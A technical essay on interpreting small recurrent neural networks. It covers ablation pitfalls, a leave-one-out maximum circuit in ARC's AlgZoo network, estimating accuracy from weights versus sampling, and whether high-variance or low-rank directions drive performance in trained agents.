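| Replacement | Unit 1, ties to first position | Unit 2, ties to first position | Either unit, random ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero at both steps | 87.5 | 50 | 68.75 |
| Zero at the first step only | 87.5 | 87.5 | 87.5 |
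| Zero at the last step only | 100 | 50 | 75 |
| The unit's mean at the last step only | 84.5 | 84.5 | 84.5 |
| 0.01 at the last step only | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| 0.01 at both steps | 87.5 | 87.5 | 87.5 |

Zeroing a unit at the first step gives the clearest result, since it causes no ties. Without unit 1, the network treats every positive x₀ as zero, so it errs when x₁ lies between zero and x₀. Without unit 2, it makes the corresponding errors on negative numbers. Each ablation causes errors on an eighth of all inputs. The one-dimensional memory of x₀ therefore needs both units, and neither is dominant.

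At the last step, either unit alone is enough to determine the answer, because unit 2 is active exactly when x₁ is the smaller number and unit 1 is active exactly when x₀ is. But the readout works by comparison, so the result of removing one unit depends on the value that replaces it. Accuracy is 99.7% when the removed unit is held at 0.01. If it is held at zero instead, the readout is tied whenever the remaining unit is silent, and the answer then depends on the software's tie rule.

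Holding unit 1 at its mean of 0.56 does more damage than holding it at 0.01 because the mean is too large. Suppose x₁ is 0.3 below x₀. Unit 1 should be silent and unit 2's activity is 0.3, but with unit 1 held at 0.56, the network wrongly chooses the first position. Li and Janson call this spoofing. The mean would still be the best constant under squared error.

Splitting the 84.5% accuracy by correct answer is even more misleading. With unit 1 fixed at its mean, the network is always right when the answer is the first position, but only 69% right when it is the second. Replacing unit 2 with its mean has the opposite effect. All the errors come from inputs on which the replaced unit should have been silent. Unit 1 is active only when the answer is the first position, and both units take part in a single comparison. The apparent double dissociation could therefore lead someone to conclude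 wrongly that unit 1 handles second-position answers and unit 2 handles first-position ones.

### One path per input

The first input can reach the output by four paths, because it can pass through either unit at each step. When both units on a path are active, the path's influence on the first output is the product of its weights, which is −1 for all four paths. For example, the path through unit 1 at both steps gives (+1) × (−1) × (+1) = −1.

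| Path of x₀ | When it is active | Share of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1, then unit 1 | 0 < x₀ < x₁ | 1/8 |
| Unit 1, then unit 2 | x₀ > 0 and x₁ < x₀ | 3/8 |
| Unit 2, then unit 1 | x₀ < 0 and x₁ > x₀ | 3/8 |
| Unit 2, then unit 2 | x₁ < x₀ < 0 | 1/8 |

Each input is a pair of independent standard Gaussian numbers, so it is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. A 45-degree wedge with its tip at the origin therefore contains an eighth of the inputs.

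On any one input, a single path carries all of x₀'s influence, so the effective number of paths, a measure used by Du and colleagues, is always 1. Averaged over inputs, no path carries more than 3/8 of the influence, and the effective number is about 3.5. A path that carries all the influence on one input can be inactive on most others, so a path analysis of a single example is weak evidence of the network's usual route.

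Leaving out the slopes, as Sharma and colleagues do, gives a third result. The four paths from x₀ then add up to −4 and the two paths from x₁ add up to +2, so x₀ seems to matter twice as much as x₁, although their true influences, −1 and +1, are equal in size.

An inactive path can also matter. Cutting only unit 1's connection to itself reduces accuracy to 94.9%. This connection carries x₀'s influence only when 0 < x₀ < x₁, and the network still answers correctly on those inputs without it. The errors occur when x₀ is positive and x₁ lies between half of x₀ and x₀. On these inputs, the derivative along this path is zero in the intact network, but the connection keeps unit 1 silent at the second step, an effect that a derivative can't detect. For example, if x₀ = 2 and x₁ = 1.5, the cut changes the final state from (0, 0.5) to (1.5, 0.5), and the network chooses the wrong position.

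### From two units to four

The next network ARC analysed has four units and 32 parameters, and it finds the second-largest of three numbers with 98.5% accuracy. ARC believes it more or less fully understands this network.

Four units over three steps allow up to 4,096 on-off patterns, which a computer can easily check. But ARC doesn't consider a pattern-by-pattern check an adequate explanation here, because each check adds to the number of coincidences left unexplained. Its analysis, which ARC credits to notes by George Robinson and Jacob Hilton, uses approximate symmetries in the weights to treat many cases together. Hilton's notes give two estimates of the network's accuracy, which use different symmetries and take different amounts of computation. Both are roughly as efficient as random sampling, whereas the estimate for the two-unit network was far more efficient. ARC is also less sure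 that this explanation is complete.

The analysis did make it possible to build a better network by hand, with an accuracy of 99.99%.

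## Do a few units carry a 16-unit network?

ARC's next network reads ten numbers and has 16 ReLU units and 432 weights: 16 from the input, 256 between the units and 160 in the readout. On Gaussian sequences, it picks the position of the second-largest number 95.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Zihao Chen trained and first analysed it before ARC standardised the code for the rest of AlgZoo.

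ARC worked out almost exactly what five of the 16 units compute. Even if those five worked perfectly, they couldn't produce the answer on their own. In a later analysis, removing almost any of the 16 units badly damaged accuracy.

### A running maximum in two units

After rescaling the units, ARC noticed that units 2 and 4 (the numbering starts at 0) receive almost nothing from the other 14. With their weights rounded to whole numbers, and x as the latest input, they follow these rules:

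new u₂ = ReLU(u₂ + u₄)

new u₄ = ReLU(x − u₂ − u₄)

Both rules depend only on the sum of the two units, s = u₂ + u₄. The sum is never negative, so the new u₂ is simply s. For u₄, one needs an identity:

ReLU(a − b) = max(a, b) − b

Both sides equal a − b when a is larger, and zero otherwise. The new u₄ is therefore max(x, s) − s, and the new sum is s + max(x, s) − s = max(x, s). Since both units start at zero, the sum is always the largest number so far, or zero if no number has been positive. Unit 2 holds the maximum from before the latest number, and unit 4 holds how much the latest number raised it.

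The sequence 2, 6, 3, 1 gives:

| Input | Unit 2 | Unit 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The 6 first appears as an increase of 4 over the old maximum of 2. One step later, the whole 6 has moved into unit 2, where it stays because no larger input follows.

### Maxima that leave one number out

Units 2 and 4 hardly receive anything from the rest of the network, but they do send signals to it. Units 6 and 7 take their recurrent input almost entirely from these two, and unit 1 takes its own from units 2, 4, 6 and 7. All three subtract the latest input. The same identity shows what each one computes:

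| Unit | New activity | What it equals | After 2, 6, 3, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | ReLU(u₂ + u₄ − x) | maximum of all numbers so far, minus x | 6 − 1 = 5 |
| 6 | ReLU(u₂ − x) | maximum without the number just before x, minus x | 6 − 1 = 5 |
| 1 | ReLU(u₂ + u₄ + u₆ − u₇ − x) | maximum without the number two before x, minus x | 3 − 1 = 2 |

Unit 6 skips a number because unit 2 is always one step behind. When x arrives, unit 2 doesn't yet include the number just before it.

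Unit 1 holds the maximum of every number except the one from two steps ago, minus the latest input. At the previous step, units 6 and 7 both subtracted the same input, so it cancels in u₆ − u₇, leaving the change in the maximum caused by the omission. Adding this change to the running maximum, u₂ + u₄, gives the maximum without the omitted number. In the example, units 6 and 7 were at 0 and 3 before the last input, so unit 1 became 6 + 0 + 0 − 3 − 1 = 2. The omitted number was the 6, which leaves 2, 3 and 1, so unit 1 now holds the second-largest number, 3, minus the latest input, 1.

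ARC continued this pattern by hand and built a 22-unit network that forms all ten leave-one-out maxima and is 99% accurate. The remaining errors may come largely from the maxima starting at zero. In 11 out of 1,024 Gaussian sequences (about 1.1%), at most one of the ten numbers is positive, so the second-largest is negative and a maximum that starts at zero can't record it. This explanation is a guess, but 1.1% is close to the network's error rate of about 1%.

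The hand-built network, which has 726 weights, shows that leave-one-out maxima can support an accurate solution. It is weaker evidence about how the trained network works, because it has six more units and ARC could not match most of the trained units to hand-built ones.

### Two sequences that look the same to five units

Suppose the numbers are 3, 6, 2, 1 instead of 2, 6, 3, 1. Under the same rules, each of the five units ends with the same value as before: 6 for unit 2, 0 for unit 4, 5 for units 6 and 7, and 2 for unit 1. But the second-largest number, 3, is now first in the sequence instead of third.

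Putting six zeros in front of both turns them into ten-number sequences. The network has no biases, so it stays at zero until the first nonzero input and then responds as it would without the added zeros. The correct answer is the ninth position for one sequence and the seventh for the other. No readout from the five units could get both right.

The complete set of ten leave-one-out maxima has the same limitation. In both sequences, leaving out the 6 gives a maximum of 3, and leaving out any other number gives 6. These maxima contain the size of the second-largest number and the position of the largest, but not the position of the second-largest. A network has to get that position from something else in its state, so the trained network needs its other 11 units to find it.

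### Fitting four units with two numbers and a delay

Two readers posted informal analyses of this one trained network as forum comments on ARC's article. Neither reports testing the AlgZoo networks that differ from it only in random seed.

The first reader looked at the recurrent input to units 1, 6, 7 and 8, meaning the weighted sum they receive from all 16 units, before the next number arrives. It closely follows this formula:

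recurrent input to unit n ≈ a_n(δ) · M + b_n(δ) · max(S, 0)

M is the largest number so far, S is the second-largest, and δ is the number of steps since M arrived. The coefficients a and b depend on the unit and on δ. The formula explains 99.2% of the variance, though closer to 95% for some subsets of the data.

ARC's formulas predict the coefficients for three of these units. Unit 7 receives the running maximum, so a should be 1 and b should be 0 at every delay. Unit 6 receives the maximum of all numbers except the latest. This is M unless M has just arrived, when it is S, so a and b should swap values at δ = 0. For unit 1, they should swap at δ = 1. The fit also describes unit 8, which ARC's derivation does not cover.

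The fit also shows that the input to these four units depends almost entirely on a delay and two of the numbers that have arrived, of which there can be up to ten. The reader had only partly explained how the weights produce the coefficients and had not worked out how the network tracks the position of the second-largest number. The formula also has separate coefficients for each unit and delay, dozens in all. This makes a high R² less impressive, although it would still be hard to achieve if these inputs depended strongly on the other numbers.

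### Almost every unit is needed

The second reader, Keane, removed units and found that almost every ablation hurt accuracy "dramatically". This is the most direct evidence on whether a few units carry the network, and it suggests they don't. If they did, most removals should have done little damage.

Keane's comment includes no figures for individual units and doesn't specify the replacement value, so some units may still matter much more than others. A table of the 16 losses, with both zero and the mean as replacements, would be easy to produce and would settle the question.

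The five-unit circuit shows how ablating one unit can make all five wrong. Suppose an experimenter holds unit 2 at zero while the network reads 2, 6, 3, 1. Unit 4 then takes the values 2, 4, 0 and 1, so at the last step it wrongly registers the 1 as a new maximum. Units 6, 7 and 1 all end at zero instead of 5, 5 and 2.

Unit 7 has a narrower role, but the circuit still depends on it because unit 1 works by subtraction. Without the −3 from unit 7, unit 1 would end at 5 instead of 2 and would no longer leave out the 6. When a network computes small differences between large quantities, each quantity can be necessary even though none of them contains the answer by itself.

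Keane also sorted the units into rough groups by their behaviour and connections: comparators, "wave" neurons, "bridge" neurons, and three special cases (units 2, 4 and 9). All the comparators fall to zero when the largest number arrives after the second-largest. When the largest comes first, the gap between the two determines which comparators are at zero. ARC's formulas explain the first pattern in units 1, 6 and 7. Each subtracts the latest input from a maximum of earlier ones, so a new record always makes the result negative, which ReLU sets to zero. Keane also observed that unit 7 does a fairly pure comparison with the running maximum, which agrees with ARC's derivation.

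### Freezing the ReLUs

A ReLU network is linear as long as the same units stay active. Once one knows which units are on at each step, one can replace each ReLU with its matrix of slopes D (1 for active units, 0 for the rest), as in the sum over paths. If no further nonzero inputs arrive, k steps reduce to a single matrix:

h(t+k) = D_k W … D₂ W D₁ W h(t) = Φ h(t)

For example, when a positive number a enters the circuit of units 2 and 4, their state becomes (0, a). If only zeros follow, unit 2 is on and unit 4 is off at every later step. The masked matrix DW then has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 0). It sends (0, a) to (a, 0), which it then leaves unchanged, and Φ equals DW after any number of steps. Φ keeps only the sum of the two units, so only one direction in their state space matters.

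Keane applied this method to all 16 units, using sequences in which only the two largest numbers were nonzero. When the second of these numbers arrives, the network's state is a fixed vector multiplied by the size of the first. Keane then adds the second number's contribution, applies ReLU once, and uses Φ for the remaining steps. This works because the pattern of active units is fairly stable after each pulse. Each ordered pair of positions has its own Φ, so there are up to 90.

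The readout V turns the final state into ten outputs, so the matrix VΦ maps the state just after the second number to those outputs. Its singular values measure how strongly the outputs respond to separate directions in that state.

| | Largest number first | Second-largest number first |
|---|---|---|
| Largest absolute eigenvalue of Φ | 0.76 to 1.05 | 1.37 to 2.91 |
| Output variance explained | 94–98%, by three singular values | 87–93%, by one singular value |

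The outputs therefore respond mainly to one, two or three of the ten possible directions. The order of the two numbers also makes a large difference. When the largest number comes second, Φ amplifies at least one direction, and a single direction accounts for most of the output.

This is a low-dimensional bottleneck in a network where almost every unit matters, though part of the compression may just come from units switching off. Φ cannot have a higher rank than the smallest number of units active at any step it covers. Each figure also describes only one choice of positions and order. If the important directions differ between choices, together they could fill many more than three dimensions.

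Another of Keane's findings suggests that the network reuses many of the same directions. The hidden state follows a spiral over time, and the readout converts the state's angle into a position. Two dimensions are enough for this, even with ten possible answers. For example, the ten outputs' weights could point in directions spaced 36 degrees apart around a circle. If the state points in one of those directions, that output is 1 and its neighbours are cos 36°, about 0.81, so the correct output is the largest.

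The spiral has the same shape whichever of the two largest numbers comes first, so the network can't use it to distinguish the largest number's position from the second-largest's. According to Keane, a smaller offset, about a quarter the size of the spiral, distinguishes them. The offset can be written as f(m) − f(s), where m and s are the positions of the largest and second-largest numbers, so swapping the two reverses its sign. In the readout, the offset lowers the output for the largest number's position and raises the output for the second-largest's.

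The offset is roughly two-dimensional. Keane places it in the same subspace as the main spiral, but the two planes overlap only partially. The first principal component of f lines up well with the spiral's second (a cosine of 0.92), while the second component of f lines up less well with the spiral's first (0.67). If the planes were identical, these cosines would be equal in size.

### Estimating accuracy from the weights

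ARC does not consider any of this a full explanation. For that, as with the smaller networks, it requires an estimate of the network's accuracy deduced from the weights, which it calls a mechanistic estimate. A very crude one is 10%, the accuracy of guessing, which takes no computation but is 85 percentage points too low.

The obvious alternative to a mechanistic estimate is random sampling, which means running the network on random sequences and counting the correct answers. ARC conjectures that, with suitable advice, a mechanistic estimate can always do at least as well as sampling for the same amount of computation, as measured by mean squared error, the average squared difference between the estimate and the true accuracy.

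Sampling is hard to beat on such a small network. For an accuracy of p, the mean squared error from N samples is p(1 − p)/N. One run of this network takes about 2,600 multiplications, so a hundred runs take about 260,000 and give a typical error of 2.1 percentage points. Ten thousand runs reduce the error to 0.2 points. A competitive method has to match these errors by analyzing the weights, using no more computation than sampling does.

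The method also has to work on more than one set of weights, because someone who already knows the answer could just write down 95.3%. ARC suggests adding enough noise to the weights to change the accuracy significantly, then averaging the squared error over many noisy copies. Averaging over networks trained from different random seeds is a better test but takes more compute.

Knowing a network's structure is most clearly useful for estimating the probability of rare events. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives an example in which an output depends on three independent conditions. Estimating the output's probability directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples, but estimating each condition's probability separately and multiplying the results takes about 3 million.

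ARC gives three reasons why its analysis of the 16-unit network falls short. Only the five units in the circuit have sparse enough connections for this approach, and most of the other 11 are more densely connected. Most of the trained units have no known counterpart in the hand-built network. The derivation also rounds the weights without tracking the error, which grows with more complex units.

Small rounding errors can matter over ten steps. Suppose unit 2's weight to itself were 0.98 instead of 1. A maximum that arrived first would pass from unit 4 to unit 2 and then shrink eight times, leaving 85% of its original value. A maximum of 2 would fall to 1.7, and unit 4 would respond to a final input of 1.8 as if it were a new maximum. On average, the largest of ten Gaussian numbers exceeds the second-largest by only about 0.54, so an estimate of the accuracy has to account for errors of this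 size.

When Keane set all but the two largest inputs to zero, accuracy rose to 100%, so the network's mistakes must involve the eight smaller inputs. The forum's frozen-ReLU analysis leaves those inputs out and therefore covers only a case in which the network makes no mistakes. It may explain much of how the network gets the right answer, but it doesn't show how often the network fails. A commenter in the thread asked Keane to turn the analysis into an accuracy estimate, noting that this would mean deducing the observed correlations from the weights. Keane responded with the matrices Φ but no estimate.

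Checking every pattern of active units isn't practical either. Sixteen units over ten steps allow up to 2¹⁶⁰ patterns, or about 10⁴⁸, although many can never occur. Such a check would also leave a separate coincidence unexplained for each of a vast number of patterns. That is far more than training can have selected for, since the whole network takes up only 13,824 bits at 32 bits per weight. ARC expects that a successful estimate would have to combine the leave-one-out features with the symmetries it used on its smaller networks, and that an algorithm would have to find most of this structure.

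ARC's standard arguably tests something other than understanding. With the formulas for units 2 and 4, a person can already see what these units do and predict what happens when one of them is removed, without any estimate of accuracy. A long calculation, by contrast, might produce an accurate estimate without showing which units matter. ARC partly concedes this when it describes its approach as "ambitious" and "mechanistic" but perhaps not "interpretability". The advantage of its standard is that it exposes gaps that a plausible explanation can hide, such as the missing account of the errors.

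### Attempts since the challenge

ARC has challenged other researchers to match sampling on this network and says doing so would be a major breakthrough. As of early December 2026, no published method seems to have done it.

ARC's own progress has been on a different kind of network, feedforward with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that calculates how each layer changes the means, covariances and some higher-order statistics of the activity, without running the network. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 ReLU units, the method beat sampling across budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of more than 100.

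The method relies on the network being wide. Wu and colleagues conjecture that its error shrinks with powers of L/n, where L is the number of hidden layers and n is their width. For their main test networks, L/n is 4/256, or about 0.016. The 16-unit network, unrolled over ten steps, would have a ratio of 10/16, or about 0.6, so extra statistics would help much less. This comparison is rough because the conjecture concerns random weights. Training probably makes accurate estimates even harder by creating strong dependencies between units, such as the cancellation between units 6 and 7.

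ARC has since launched a prize contest to improve on these methods, again for random feedforward networks. The first phase used 32 layers of 256 units. One contestant, blogging as jamesrahenry, reports that methods based purely on formulas did worse than carefully designed sampling at this depth. In *Returning to ARC*, the organisation's new executive director bets that finding an explanation for what a trained network does need not be much harder than training it, but puts the odds at "less than 50-50".

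Language models may be able to help. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026), in *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, gave GPT-6 Astra the weights of small networks and asked it to build, modify or analyse them, with at most 50 runs of a network per attempt. It passed all 448 tests in which the weights alone determined the answer, and 256 of 271 in which the answer also depended on a stated statistical model, such as Gaussian inputs, the kind of problem ARC has posed. Of its 243 failures, 241 involved trained weights. The benchmark allows more computation than ARC's challenge. Each attempt could use up to an hour of computing time, long enough to run a 432-weight network millions of times.

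## Are the largest directions the ones that performance depends on?

The frozen-ReLU analysis of the 16-unit network ranked directions by how strongly the outputs responded to them. In larger networks, researchers more often rank directions by size. For activity, size means the variance along a principal component. For recurrent weights, it means the singular value of a connectivity mode, one term in the singular value decomposition:

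W = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Mode k takes the activity along v_k, multiplies it by the singular value s_k and adds the result to the units' input along u_k. The first mode has the largest singular value. Hawes and Nolan tested both rankings on agents that keep track of their location. The largest directions carried information about location, but good performance also depended on much smaller ones.

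### The case for starting with the largest

In the networks that Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic studied, the low-rank part of the weights determines the main dynamics. They used this to find the minimal connectivity that particular computations require. If trained networks work the same way, an analyst can keep a handful of modes, ignore the rest, and describe the computation with a few equations.

In some trained networks, performance does depend mainly on the largest directions. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) examines a 256-unit network that adds numbers and reports the remainder after division by a fixed number. The 32 largest recurrent modes, together with the 12 largest from each of the other weight matrices, were enough for 100% accuracy. Keeping only the smaller modes reduced accuracy to chance, which was under 1%.

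### Large variance, small effect

A direction's effect on the output depends on its variance and on how strongly the output responds to it. For a linear readout with weights w, the variance of the output is:

Var(y) = λ₁(w·p₁)² + λ₂(w·p₂)² + …

Here λ_k is the variance along principal component p_k. Suppose the first component has a variance of 100 and a readout weight of 0.01, while the second has a variance of 1 and a readout weight of 1. The first accounts for 99% of the variance in the activity but only 1% of the variance in the output.

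Training can produce this mismatch. In *Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks*, Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues (2023) trained networks to produce a signal that rotates clockwise or anticlockwise. In a network that started with small readout weights, the two largest principal components were enough to reconstruct the output almost perfectly (R² = 0.99). In one that started with large readout weights, the same reconstruction failed (R² = 0.005), and exceeding 0.9 took eight components. Activity along this second network's two largest components rotated in the same direction for both outputs. PCA alone would hardly have distinguished the two networks, since four components explained 90% of the variance in the first and five did in the second.

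The size of the readout weights matters because the output is the product of three quantities: the length of the readout vector, the length of the activity vector and the correlation between them. Schuessler and colleagues added noise during training, and stable dynamics then required fairly large activity. When the readout vector was also large, the correlation had to be small to keep the output from being too big. They note that the default settings of standard software produce large readout weights, so this mismatch between activity and readout may be common.

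A large component that the readout barely uses can still matter. When Schuessler and colleagues briefly pushed the second network's activity along its largest components, the output was still out of step long afterwards. A push of the same size along the readout direction changed the output much more at first, but the network soon recovered. The largest components kept the rotation going, while a much smaller component determined which way the output turned.

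Variance can also reflect how easy a feature was to learn. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feedforward network trained to identify two yes-or-no features of its input, one simple and one complicated. It identified both reliably, but the simple feature accounted for over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer and the complicated one for about 5%. Features learned first tended to account for more variance, although this explained only part of the gap. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) gives a more extreme example from the language model GPT-2, where keeping the eight largest of 768 dimensions preserved about 95% of the variance but ruined the model's predictions.

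### A task that requires tracking location

The agents in Hawes and Nolan's main task move along a track 200 units long, with a reward zone from 95 to 105 and a "black box" region at each end. At every step, an agent either stops or goes forward at a random speed. Its inputs are its speed, whether it is in a black box and whether it has just received a reward. On half the trials, a cue also switches on inside the reward zone. On the rest, the agent has to add up its speeds to find the zone.

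Hawes and Nolan trained the agents by reinforcement learning, with 20 points for stopping in the zone and a penalty of 0.2 for each unnecessary stop. They trained 162 models, using three random seeds for each of 54 combinations of settings. The networks had 64, 256 or 512 recurrent units, with ReLU or tanh, and different numbers of layers before and after the recurrent part. Ninety-two models learned the task well enough to analyse. Most of the detailed results come from one agent with 512 ReLU units. It still stopped in the right place when Hawes and Nolan halved or doubled all its speeds, so it wasn't just counting steps.

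### Clamping principal components

To test which components the agent used, Hawes and Nolan converted its hidden state into component values at every step, changed some of them and converted the result back into unit activities:

z = Pᵀ(h − μ)

h′ = μ + P z′

The columns of P are the principal components, μ is the average state, and z′ is z with the chosen values replaced. Both the next recurrent step and the output layers receive h′ instead of h. Setting a component's value to zero holds the activity along that component at its average, which is a mean ablation of that direction.

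With only the first four components free to vary, the agent still tracked its location, but it performed worse. It needed the first 15 to get over 99% of the reward, and more than 35 to do so at unfamiliar speeds.

Clamping components one at a time showed that their importance did not follow their variance. Components 1, 2 and 4 were necessary for tracking location and earning rewards. Component 3, which mainly carried speed, seemed to matter only when speeds differed from those in training. Component 6 accounted for only 4.1% of the variance, but clamping it reduced performance on uncued trials by 93%. Clamping these later components had little effect on how well one could decode location from the activity, so the agent could fail even when its activity still encoded location.

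The damage from clamping component 6 could have been spoofing if the clamp put the network in an abnormal state. Hawes and Nolan found that, with the clamp on, the activity stayed on its usual path and single units stayed within their usual ranges. By contrast, increasing all recurrent weights by 10% drove the activity far off the path and reduced the reward to 12.8%. These checks make gross disruption unlikely, but some spoofing remains possible because units with ordinary individual activity levels can still form an unusual combination.

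Hawes and Nolan also ran a stronger test than ablation on the leading components. They held components 1 and 2 at the values they normally take at one location while the agent kept moving along the track. The agent never stopped when those values corresponded to a location far from the reward zone, and it stopped everywhere when they corresponded to a location in the zone or just before it. Clamping affected cued trials too, so the cue did not simply override the internal estimate of location. This is good evidence that the agent uses these two components to decide when to stop.

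### Cutting the weights down to their largest modes

The agent's recurrent weights had full rank, but the first two singular values were on average 5.2 times the mean of the others. The corresponding directions, u₁ and u₂, closely matched the first two principal components. Activity along them tracked location but carried almost no information about speed. So far, these results fit the low-rank account well.

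Hawes and Nolan then rebuilt the weight matrix from its k largest modes, without retraining. With five modes, the agent earned over 75% of the reward at the training speeds, and its first stops on uncued trials were in the reward zone. But it stopped too often after the zone, and it needed at least 224 modes to earn over 99% of the reward. Agents with reduced matrices did worse at unfamiliar speeds. At half speed, the agent with 128 modes no longer earned any reward on uncued trials, because it either overshot the zone or never stopped. At double speed, agents with few modes tended to stop too early.

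The first two modes are less dominant than the ratio of 5.2 to 1 suggests. If each has 5.2 times the average singular value of the other 510, the two together account for at most about 10% of the sum of the squared weights, so keeping only those two modes removes at least 90% of that sum.

The results were similar in a maze with five possible reward zones. There, 64 modes were enough for the agent to earn the maximum reward, but it took less efficient routes than at full rank, and its activity encoded its location less accurately.

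A large singular value also doesn't guarantee a large response. Wan and Rosenbaum found that feedback cancels input along the strong term's direction in a linear network where that term multiplies activity by −10. The steady response to a constant input x is (I − W)⁻¹x, so an input of size 1 along that direction produces a response of 1/(1 + 10), or about 0.09. An input in a random direction produced a response more than 11 times as large.

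### How weak modes correct the estimate of location

Hawes and Nolan traced much of the damage to errors in how the two leading modes responded to speed. They moved the agent at a constant speed and then changed it for a single step. Activity in these two modes moved too far or not far enough, depending on the location, but the full network corrected the error at the next step. When they cut the weights down to two modes just before that step, the error remained. Keeping four modes reduced the error, but matching the full network took more than 224.

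A simplified example shows why such errors matter most at unfamiliar speeds. Suppose that at speed s, the leading modes advance the location estimate by 1.25s − 0.5 per step. This is correct at a speed of 2, and the errors tend to cancel if the training speeds vary around 2. But the estimate advances by only 0.75 per step at a speed of 1, and by 4.5 at a speed of 4. An agent that leaves the black box at 30 and stops when its estimate reaches 95 would actually stop at about 117 at the slow speed and 88 at the fast one, missing the zone in both cases. Adding 0.5 − 0.25s at the next step would fix both errors. This correction averages zero at the training speeds, so removing it would do much less harm at those speeds.

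In the real network, the later modes can't add their correction to the recurrent input along u₁, because their directions are all perpendicular to u₁. Within a single step, they can change the activity along u₁ only through the ReLU. Suppose mode 1 gives two units the inputs (1, 1), and a later mode adds (2, −2). The inputs still sum to 2, but after the ReLU the activity is (3, 0) instead of (1, 1), so it sums to 3.

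Later modes can also affect mode 1 more slowly, by changing the activity along their own directions, which then affects mode 1 at the next step. To test this, Hawes and Nolan removed connections between modes and ran the agent at half speed. Removing the connections from later modes to mode 1 or 2 quickly reduced the reward on uncued trials to zero, while removing those to later modes left it above 99%. Removing the self-connection of mode 1 or 2 also reduced the reward to zero, but removing self-connections from mode 4 onwards had no effect. The two leading modes therefore maintain the estimate, and many weak signals keep it accurate.

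### Does the agent need 15 directions or 224?

Hawes and Nolan conclude that accuracy and generalisation require high-rank connectivity. But their clamping results imply that a much lower rank can be enough. If P_k contains the k components that remain free, the recurrent input after clamping is:

W h′ = (W P_k P_kᵀ) h + a constant

The matrix in brackets has rank at most k, so a clamped agent is equivalent to one with rank-k recurrent weights, apart from changes to its biases and output weights. At the training speeds, 15 free components gave over 99% of the reward, so recurrent weights of rank 15 are enough. At unfamiliar speeds, the agent needed more than 35 free components. If 40 components were enough, recurrent weights of rank 40 would be too, and a better choice of directions might allow a lower rank.

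The two counts differ because they use different rankings. A mode with a large singular value contributes no recurrent input if the activity along its input direction v is always zero. Suppose one mode has a singular value of 10 and activity of 0, while another has a singular value of 1 and activity of 5. All the recurrent input comes from the second mode, but a rank-one truncation keeps only the first.

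In 2022, Krause, Cook and colleagues, in *Operative dimensions in unconstrained connectivity of recurrent neural networks*, proposed ranking directions by their effect on the dynamics. They remove a direction a (of length 1) from the output side of the weight matrix and measure how far the network's next state moves:

Ŵ = W − a(aᵀW)

Δf = ‖x(t+1) − x̂(t+1)‖

Here x̂ is the state of the network with weights Ŵ. At each of more than 100 states along the network's usual trajectories, they find the directions whose removal changes the next state most. They then combine these directions across states into what they call operative dimensions.

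If r is the units' output, removing the direction a changes the recurrent input Wr by a(a·Wr). At each state, this change is largest when a points along Wr and zero when a is perpendicular to it, so the top direction is that of the recurrent input. Combining the states amounts to PCA on the recurrent input without subtracting the mean. The operative dimensions are therefore also the "largest" directions, but of the recurrent input rather than of the weights.

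Krause and colleagues applied the method to 100-unit tanh networks trained on a cued decision task and on producing sine waves. They counted a reduced network as matching the original if its error was at most four times the original's.

| Network | Largest modes needed | Directions needed when ranked by activity or effect |
|---|---|---|
| Location agent, over 99% reward at training speeds | 224 of 512 | 15 principal components |
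| Cued decision | 88 of 100 | 15 operative dimensions |
| Sine waves | 86 of 100 | 29 operative dimensions |

Performance also didn't improve steadily as Krause and colleagues added modes in order of size. In one context, a decision network with 60 modes got both choices right, but adding the 61st made it give the same answer for both. The extra mode changed the dynamics only slightly, in the region the activity passed through at the start of a trial, but this was enough to send the activity to the wrong endpoint. A threshold such as "at least 224 modes" may therefore depend on where a few crucial modes fall in the ranking.

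Operative dimensions reproduce the dynamics only near the sampled states, which limits how well they generalise. Choosing the states at random made the reduced networks much worse, and dimensions found in one context of the decision task worked poorly in the other. Operative dimensions found for the location agent at the training speeds could easily miss corrections that matter only at other speeds. Finding them again with states from half and double speed would show how many directions the corrections need.

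### What a network uses and what its task needs

One reply to Hawes and Nolan is that low rank is enough for simpler tasks. Valente, Pillow and Ostojic, in *Extracting computational mechanisms from neural data using low-rank RNNs*, support this with a method that fits new low-rank networks to the activity of a trained full-rank one. For a cued decision task, a rank-1 network reproduced the original's activity and made the right decisions. Truncating the original weights instead required keeping four or five modes to match it, and many more under some training settings. For comparing two stimuli across a delay, rank 2 was enough. But the required rank grew with memory load, rising linearly with K when the network had to report the K-th most recent of a series of inputs.

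Truncating a network without retraining it shows what that network relies on, but another network may solve the same task with far fewer modes. Adding up speeds requires only one running total, and the three-unit adding network does it with rank-one weights at any speed. An agent must also know when to stop and when to start again, but it's hard to see why this would need hundreds of modes. Gradient descent may just tend to solve this task in a complicated way.

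Some of the many modes may also be left over from before training. In *The interplay between randomness and structure during learning in RNNs*, Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues (2020) split the final weights into the random initial weights and the change from training. On three simple tasks, they could reduce the change to between 2 and 10 modes with little loss of performance, as long as they kept the initial weights intact. In an LSTM that classified film reviews, 10 modes of the change were enough, but when they truncated the entire matrices instead, they had to keep more than half of the modes.

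The trained networks still depended on their initial random weights, however. When Schuessler and colleagues shuffled those weights and left the learned change alone, performance on the three simple tasks dropped sharply, because training had adapted the change to those particular weights. The location agents also started from random weights, so their dependence on 224 modes doesn't show that training built 224 modes of structure. Truncating only the learned change would help separate the structure training built from the contribution of the initial weights.

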